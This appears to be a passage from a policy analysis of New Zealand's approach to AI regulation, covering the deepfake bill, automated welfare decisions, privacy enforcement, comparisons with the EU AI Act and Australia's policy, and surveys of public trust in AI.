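Lawyers and advocates support the bill's aim but have found problems in its drafting. The New Zealand Law Society's *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026) says it is unclear how a court should decide whom an image "appears" to show. A woman might consent to an altered video of herself that acquaintances mistake for someone else, and the bill doesn't explain whether the court should ask those acquaintances, close friends or a stranger. The society also worries that the bill's literal words would cover satire, such as a video of a politician in long woolly underpants made to mock a cut to pensioners' heating payments. It suggests a defence for images that are solely satire or political comment.

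The Helen Clark Foundation (2026), a public policy think tank, identified a gap in the bill, which covers only deepfakes made without consent. It would not apply if a person agreed to a partner making a deepfake but not to the partner sharing it. For real images, the Harmful Digital Communications Act covers sharing without consent even when the subject agreed to the recording. Parliament could close the gap with a small change to the bill's wording.

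In a statement from ACT, McClure described the bill as "a simple tweak to existing laws" rather than a new regulatory regime. The Otago Daily Times' *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (2026) reports that she called it a "first step" at a select committee hearing in July 2026 and encouraged MPs to consider wider changes, possibly including regulation of AI. The bill would not ban nudify apps, which the Children's Commission, Mana Mokopuna, sought among other measures in its *Submission to the Social Services and Community Select Committee* (2026).

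The bill is not law. Parliament drew it from the members' ballot in October 2025, Dexter reported in *Deepfake bill gets unanimous support*, and every party backed it at its first reading in May 2026. The committee had until 19 November to report back (New Zealand Parliament, 2026), but the election came first. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves, interest.co.nz explained, though the new House can vote to reinstate them. The unanimous vote makes reinstatement likely, but until the bill passes, police can charge people only with the offences that were available in 2024.

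### Automated decisions about benefits

Parliament did change welfare law, mainly to allow more automation. It passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 under urgency in late May, without select committee hearings. The Act lets the Ministry of Social Development (MSD), which pays benefits, approve an automated system to make "any decision" or exercise any power under specified provisions, with safeguards. Earlier law allowed this only for particular tasks.

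The Ministry of Social Development's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026) defines an automated decision as one without substantial human involvement and describes three main uses. In a regular benefit review, the system renews the payment if the person confirms that MSD's information is correct, and suspends it if the person doesn't reply in time. In a medical review, it can process certain medical certificates when nothing has changed, and suspends the benefit if there is no reply. It also removes a child from a caregiver's benefit when the child turns 18, unless the caregiver shows that the child is still in education and financially dependent. MSD normally has to give at least 20 working days' notice. If someone hasn't responded after eight weeks, MSD can cancel most benefits.

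The ministry expects only the rule about 18-year-olds to save money, about NZ$20.5 million over five years. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) puts the reduction in benefits at NZ$55 million over four years. The ministry's figure is net of operating costs, which may explain part of the difference.

MSD has to follow a standard for automated decisions, and the Act sets out what the standard must consider. MSD must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commissioner on the standard. If officials can't remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in a process, a person has to be substantially involved in the decision. MSD also gives public notice of the systems it approves. New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* lists one for reviewing two benefits paid to people caring for other people's children.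 Existing rights of appeal remain. Louise Upston, the responsible minister, said in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that the change did not affect who was eligible for help.

These are real safeguards, and MSD strengthened its oversight of automation after an expert committee on legislation warned about such a broad power. The Privacy Commissioner welcomed the safeguards but remained concerned about the general power. MSD acknowledges that Māori are overrepresented in the welfare system, but it did not consult them on the specific proposals. When asked whether the bill created or amended a decision-making power that could significantly affect people's rights, MSD answered "no", although it says elsewhere in the same document that payments could fall or stop. That answer makes sense only if moving a decision from an official to a computer doesn't count as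 changing the power.

Labour argues in its AI Action Plan that AI "shouldn't make decisions about people's lives on its own", and cites the MSD law. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) covers the debate, in which Labour MP Helen White complained that officials had blacked out the part of the impact statement explaining what problem the bill would solve. She also argued that people on benefits are among the most disconnected and need human contact. Another Labour MP, Ingrid Leary, saw automation as a way to replace staff, who could lose their jobs.

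Other MPs compared the law to Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded repayments from welfare recipients and that an inquiry linked to suicides. Robodebt estimated people's debts by averaging their annual income, and MSD has not described using any similar method. The law is more like Robodebt in how it affects people who do not answer a letter. Someone who is in hospital or has moved house can lose a payment they are entitled to, even when the system applies its rule correctly.

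MSD said it would not use generative AI for these decisions, and National's Scott Simpson described them as "simple, rules based". The Human Rights Commission uses an OECD definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its input how to produce a result. A fixed rule that suspends a payment after a missed deadline may not meet that definition, so an AI Act that adopted the definition might not cover it. Rules on automated decisions by government would suit these decisions better.

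More complex systems would also be harder to scrutinise under the Official Information Act. The Act helps people find out how an agency reached a decision about them, but Andrew Lensen told The Spinoff that it works poorly if an AI system can't explain what it did. Parliament could address that by barring agencies from using systems whose decisions they can't explain.

### The Privacy Commissioner's powers

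The Privacy Act applies to most uses of AI that involve information about identifiable people. Organisations must collect only what they need, take reasonable steps to check that it is accurate before using it, and let people see and correct it. They must also keep it reasonably secure and report serious breaches, as Mondaq's *Navigating AI security and cyber washing for New Zealand businesses* sets out. A clinic that pastes patient notes into a public chatbot could break several of these rules. It is less clear what the Act can do about personal information that an overseas company has already used to train a model, since correcting a record does not remove its effect on the model.

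The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, can investigate complaints, order organisations to comply and publicly name those that break the rules, but he can't fine them for misusing personal information. Only a court can impose the Privacy Act's NZ$10,000 fines, which are for offences such as failing to report a serious breach or ignoring a compliance notice. Someone who has been harmed can seek damages from the Human Rights Review Tribunal, but has to find out about the misuse first. Webster has asked for civil penalties for serious breaches, a right to have personal information erased, and stronger protections around automated decisions. The government could make all three changes by amending the Act.

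Webster has made more progress on rules than on penalties. The biometrics code that MBIE cited to Lensen took effect in November 2025, with extra time for organisations already using the technology. Before a shop installs facial recognition, it must check that the system is effective and that the benefits justify the intrusion on privacy. It must also put safeguards in place and tell people about the system. With some exceptions, the code restricts the use of biometrics to guess someone's emotions or to sort people by characteristics such as ethnicity.

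The code is the best evidence for the government's approach, because it sets duties before any harm occurs. But a breach leads to the same remedies as any other breach of privacy, so a large retailer faces little financial risk unless many people bring claims. The code also can't cover people the Act exempts, including most individuals who collect information for personal or domestic purposes. Smart glasses make that exemption a problem, because they let a private person film strangers without their noticing. According to MacManus, Webster warned in August 2026 that the Act needed another look because of the glasses, and Paul Goldsmith, the minister who responded, said the government might consider regulations in the next term.

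### Which gaps need more than an amendment

Parliament could deal with many of these problems without a general AI law. It could fix the drafting of McClure's bill and pass it, give the Privacy Commissioner real penalties to use, and set a general rule for automated government decisions. Lensen, though a leading critic of the strategy, also favours updating several existing Acts, including the Official Information Act and the Fair Trading Act. The government is right that existing law provides a workable base on these points, but it has been slow to make the amendments its own approach requires.

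Existing law is harder to apply to online platforms. Mudgway points out that AI tools can automate abuse and spread it across hundreds of accounts, while New Zealand's system handles complaints one at a time. The District Court can order a website to remove material, but a company that disobeys can be fined at most NZ$20,000. Adding offences would not help much when the offender is anonymous or the app's owner is overseas. In *How our lawmakers should respond to AI-related copyright issues*, Yuvaraj asks who is liable for deepfake pornography when the companies involved operate across borders. New Zealand law does not clearly settle this.

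A regulator with power over platforms would help more. In 2023 the Department of Internal Affairs drew up plans for a regulator that could fine platforms, but the minister, Brooke van Velden, scrapped the proposal. In March 2026 a select committee recommended an independent online safety regulator and a ban on apps that create or distribute non-consensual deepfakes, according to the National Party's *Final report into youth harm online released by select committee* (2026). Such a regulator would need its own statute, but that statute wouldn't have to be an AI Act, since much online abuse doesn't involve AI.

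The case for a general AI law is strongest for private-sector decisions that people can't see, such as an employer's shortlist or an insurer's risk score. Such a law could require firms to test high-risk systems, keep records and tell people when software has helped decide something about them. Another privacy code might achieve some of this, because nearly all these systems use personal information. But privacy principles govern how a firm handles information, and a firm can do that properly and still make an unfair decision. To require testing for bias across the economy, Parliament would need to add duties to the Human Rights Act or pass a general law, and in either case fund someone to check that firms complied.

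## The European and Australian comparisons, and the dispute over trust and adoption

The European Union already has a general AI law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages until August 2028. Andrew Lensen and Chris McGavin, two authors of the open letter, both want New Zealand to learn from it, though neither wants to copy it whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk:

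- Unacceptable risk covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminate scraping of the internet for faces to build a recognition database.
- High risk covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control, which the Act allows under strict duties.
- Transparency risk covers systems such as chatbots and image generators. Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and businesses that publish deepfakes must label them.
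- Minimal risk covers everything else, such as spam filters, and brings no duties.

Most AI falls into the lowest level. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the share at 85%, but officials made that estimate while preparing the proposal for the Act, before ChatGPT came out. Chatbots and image generators have spread since then, so the share is probably lower now.

A company that sells a high-risk system must assess and reduce the system's risks, use data good enough to limit discriminatory results, and make human oversight possible. It must also keep logs, write technical documentation and register the system in an EU database. A business that uses the system must have a person oversee it. These duties address a weakness in New Zealand's discrimination law, which relies on rejected applicants to suspect that software was unfair. European authorities will be able to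 check a company's records even if no applicant has complained.

*Article 99*, a guide to the penalties by the software consultancy INNOQ, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. Large companies face whichever amount is higher and small firms whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, which is still more than the maximum fine under New Zealand's Privacy Act.

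### Three tools under the Act

McGavin explained risk-based regulation by comparing a spell checker, which would need few rules, with facial recognition, which would need many. The EU Act mostly works this way, but it classifies facial recognition by how people use it.

| Tool and use | Treatment under the Act | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Spell checker | Minimal risk; no duties | None |
| Software that ranks job applicants | High risk | 2 December 2027 |
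| Face recognition to unlock a phone | Not high risk | None |
| Matching security footage to a database to identify a shoplifter | High risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Police scanning faces in public places in real time | Generally banned | 2 February 2025 |

The spell checker comes closest to having a duty under the transparency rules. Companies that make generative AI must mark the text it produces so that software can detect it, but the European Commission (2026) exempts tools that assist with "standard editing". According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, this includes correcting spelling and grammar. The exemption would not cover new paragraphs written by the tool.

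Job-applicant screening is clearly high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that compares CVs with a job description and lists the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can override the list, but the software is still high-risk because the list strongly influences whom they consider. Software that only checks whether a lawyer's bar membership number is genuine would be exempt. The company selling the software decides whether an exemption applies, so the rules depend partly on honest self-assessment. A company can't claim an exemption for software that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they would perform at work.

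Facial recognition is harder to classify. The high-risk category covers "remote" identification, in which people do not actively take part. In examples from the European Commission, matching a stadium's security footage to a database after an incident is high-risk. A camera used to spot banned visitors at the stadium entrance is not, because people have to step in front of it to get in. A supermarket that checks faces at the door against a watchlist might argue that its system is like the entrance camera.

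New Zealand's biometrics code does not depend on that distinction. It already requires a shop to show that facial recognition is effective and proportionate, while the EU's high-risk duties will not start for another year. European data protection law also restricts the use of people's faces, so European shoppers have some protection in the meantime. But for this use of AI, New Zealand's method of writing rules under an existing statute has produced specific duties sooner than the AI Act.

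### What the EU has postponed

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 29 June, the EU's member governments gave final approval to a delay, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

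Much of the Act already applies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the first bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The transparency rules followed in August 2026, when authorities also began enforcing the Act. The law that delayed the high-risk duties also bans AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Laura McClure's bill in New Zealand contains no such ban.

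The European Commission linked the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the duties. European governments also wanted to reduce paperwork and make the EU more competitive. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that the policy would harm consumers. He warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing.

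The postponement weakens the critics' case. Lensen wrote in July 2025 that the EU had "stood fast" against lobbying for a delay, which is no longer true. More importantly, there are no results yet from the high-risk duties to show whether they reduce discrimination in hiring or how much they cost a typical firm. Even after December 2027, the effects may appear slowly, because the Act generally covers older high-risk systems only if their makers significantly modify them.

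The EU has not abandoned the duties, though, and the problem with standards partly supports the critics' preference for something simpler. The legal scholar Ebers (2024) criticised the Act for closed risk categories, limited use of empirical evidence and rules that overlap with other laws. New Zealand could avoid some of these problems by starting with a few uses, such as hiring and insurance, and adding others when it had evidence of harm.

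### Australia's change of course

Australia came close to adopting a simpler model. In September 2024 its government proposed mandatory guardrails, or binding duties for high-risk AI. To decide whether a use was high-risk, officials would consider how severe and widespread the harm might be to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups, and to society. The most capable general-purpose models would count as high-risk automatically, because nobody could foresee all their uses. This approach was more flexible than the EU's fixed list but would have made it harder for a firm to know whether the duties applied to it.

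The proposal contained ten guardrails. Developers and users of high-risk AI would have had to:

- make someone accountable for compliance, and manage the system's risks
- check the quality of their data, and test the system before and after release
- keep a person able to intervene
- tell people when they were dealing with AI, and let them challenge its results
- share information with other firms in the supply chain, keep records and have their compliance assessed

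McGavin called this proposal a very good example when the open letter came out in September 2025. Three months later, the Australian government published a National AI Plan that dropped it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Technology* (2026) says the plan moves away from mandatory guardrails towards "reliance on existing legal frameworks", which is close to New Zealand's policy. The commission still wants binding guardrails and complains that most AI-specific safeguards are voluntary.

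Australia has only partly adopted the light-touch approach, however. Its government is setting up an AI Safety Institute to test and monitor new systems. It has also promised a law giving online services a duty of care, which would require them to reduce foreseeable harms instead of waiting for complaints. New Zealand has no such institute or duty of care.

In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Spinoff reported that Albanese wanted a whole-of-government approach to replace regulation by issue and sector. Tukaki (2026), in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI*, describes the office's job as coordinating policy and regulation. Neither account mentions a power to fine companies or a revival of the guardrails. Australia is therefore a good precedent for the New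 Zealand office that Lensen and Labour want, but no longer for an AI Act.

### Whether New Zealand would gain from alignment

Lensen told The Spinoff in August 2026 that New Zealand could gain a lot by matching one of its partners. "We can copy their homework", Lensen said, and large technology companies would find it easier to comply. The Spinoff added in brackets that the partners could be Australia or the EU, "which have implemented similar regulations". That is wrong about Australia, and it obscures a difficult choice between the two approaches. Matching the EU would mean passing an AI Act, while matching Australia would mean continuing to rely on existing law and adding institutions and a duty of care.

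The argument about compliance is strongest for a company that already sells the same product in Europe. If New Zealand accepted the company's European paperwork, the extra cost would be small. A New Zealand firm with only local customers would have no such paperwork, and the duties would be new to it. Alignment also conflicts somewhat with the critics' wish for a local version, because the more New Zealand changed the European rules to suit Te Tiriti or its small firms, the less of its European paperwork a foreign company could reuse.

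Olivia Erdelyi, one of the letter's signatories, suggests also looking at the technical AI standards from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. A firm could use the same standard in several countries even if their laws differed. This would suit New Zealand better than choosing between the European and Australian approaches, but a standard protects people only if firms follow it, and someone would still have to require them to.

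Lensen also argues that without regulation New Zealand looks "out of touch, like someone you don't want to trade with", because its trading partners all have some AI rules. This is the weakest part of the case, because Lensen gave no example of a lost sale or a reluctant buyer, and had written a year earlier that two important trading partners, Japan and Singapore, were among the most relaxed countries on AI. Australia has since moved in the same direction.

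New Zealand exporters can come under the EU's AI Act even without a domestic law. The Act covers any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains that it should also cover foreign firms that intend their systems' output to be used in the EU. The Act's own wording, in the copy archived by the research group ETO, is broader because it requires only that the output is "used in the Union".

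A Wellington company that sells applicant-ranking software to a German employer will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns American and British companies that they may also be covered if they use such software to assess candidates in the EU, and the same would apply to a New Zealand company. But a farm that uses AI to manage its cows would not be covered just because it exports milk to Europe, since the milk is not the AI system's output.

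This reach further weakens the trade argument, because exporters must satisfy European law whatever the New Zealand government decides. But it also makes the government's worry about costs less serious for those exporters, who will have to comply anyway. And it leaves New Zealanders with less protection than the exporters' foreign customers. The Wellington company, for example, could test its software for bias before selling it in Germany and sell an untested version at home.

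### Whether rules deter investment or encourage it

Both sides of the economic argument say that uncertainty makes firms hold back from using AI. The government says firms fear new compliance duties, while McGavin and Erdelyi say firms do not know what the rules are. When EU officials explained the AI Act, they argued, like the critics, that legal uncertainty and a lack of trust could slow the uptake of AI.

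Both sides can cite the EU's experience. A company can check the AI Act to see whether its hiring software needs testing, which is more than New Zealand law offers. But the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to apply, and the delay to those duties became law only in the final week. Companies that prepared on time had worked to a deadline that then moved, while those that waited saved money. A complicated statute can also create uncertainty, especially if lawmakers pass it before the standards are ready.

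The effect of new rules would also depend on the kind of investment. Invest NZ, the agency that seeks foreign capital, is promoting New Zealand as a place for AI data centres. Data centre owners need land, electricity and building consent, and The Spinoff reports that the consent process is the same as for any other building. A rule that employers must test hiring software would hardly affect them, whereas the Greens' proposed moratorium on data centres would stop new projects.

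Joshua Yuvaraj's warning that companies may leave strict countries for permissive ones applies more to developers than to users. New Zealand builds few large models, and most of the proposals concern how people use AI within the country. A bank could not avoid a New Zealand rule on lending decisions by moving its software to Singapore if the rule covered loans to New Zealanders. A more realistic danger is that a foreign supplier would decide not to meet a separate set of requirements for a market of about five million people. That is a good reason to keep local rules close to foreign ones rather than to have none.

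Erdelyi says studies show that legal uncertainty is keeping AI adoption in New Zealand below its best level, but doesn't name them. The survey of small and medium firms that Spark publicised points to other obstacles, mainly a lack of understanding and doubts about AI's value. Clearer rules might help firms that worry about privacy, but not those that see no use for AI. Neither side has produced a New Zealand study that measures the effect of regulation, or its absence, on adoption.

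### High use and high distrust

In 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Lensen noted that New Zealand came third from last for trust in AI, and also cited a 2024 survey in which 66% of New Zealanders said they were nervous about AI's impacts. The 2024 survey came before the strategy, so the strategy can't have caused that nervousness.

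AI use is high all the same. Lensen, Plaut and colleagues report in *Could NZ’s next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* that nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the past year and more than half used them at least weekly. The figures come from a 2026 survey by InternetNZ, the non-profit that manages the country's .nz web addresses. The yearly figure includes anyone who tried a chatbot once, so the weekly one is better evidence of regular use. Datacom's figure for business use is 91% and MYOB's is 36%, partly because MYOB looked at smaller firms and counted only those "proactively" using AI.

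The surveys' attitude questions also measure different things. Lensen and colleagues cite one survey in which half of respondents were extremely or very concerned about misinformation, privacy and misuse, and another in which only a quarter thought current safeguards were enough to make AI safe. A person could be very worried about fake videos in an election and still trust an app that transcribes meetings. A country's rank is even less informative without the scores, because small differences could separate many countries in the middle or near the bottom.

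Many New Zealanders probably use AI while distrusting it. If 66% were nervous about AI and nearly 80% used it at the same time, more than four in ten people would have to be in both groups. But based on the other two figures alone, the half who are very concerned and the half who use AI every week could be almost entirely different people. Researchers would need to publish how the same respondents answered both questions to show how much these groups overlap.

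High use shows that distrust has not kept most people away from AI altogether, but they have not necessarily accepted its risks, since they often have little choice. Michael Daubs pointed out when the open letter came out that Google puts AI summaries in its search results and Microsoft builds its assistant into Windows, so people may use AI without noticing. They also have no say when an employer uses AI to screen their application or an insurer uses it to calculate their premium, which are the uses critics most want rules for.

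The critics could reply that distrust affects which AI people use and how much. Lensen and colleagues cite a survey in which two thirds of respondents said they would stop using a company's products if its use of AI worried them. People often don't do what they say they would in surveys, but the same article mentions reports that users deleted ChatGPT at three times the usual rate after OpenAI agreed to broad military use of its systems. That suggests some customers will leave a company they object to, though they may switch to another chatbot.

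None of these surveys can show whether regulation would increase trust, or whether more trust would increase adoption. People might distrust AI because the law is weak, or because of news about deepfakes, fear for their jobs or bad experiences with chatbots. Comparing countries would not settle the question either, since those with strict laws differ from New Zealand in many other ways. A better test would follow the same people or firms before and after a law took effect. Europe could provide such a test from December 2027 if researchers begin collecting data beforehand.

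Lensen and colleagues call the survey results a "clear mandate" for safe and responsible AI. The results support stronger safeguards, given how few people think the present ones are enough, but they don't favour an AI Act over better enforcement of existing law. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Lensen added that New Zealanders' distrust was "a good thing", because it could make them more careful about where they used AI. This differs from the argument that New Zealand should regulate to raise trust and adoption. If Lensen is right, some firms that decide against an AI tool are choosing sensibly, and higher adoption would not by itself show that a policy had worked.
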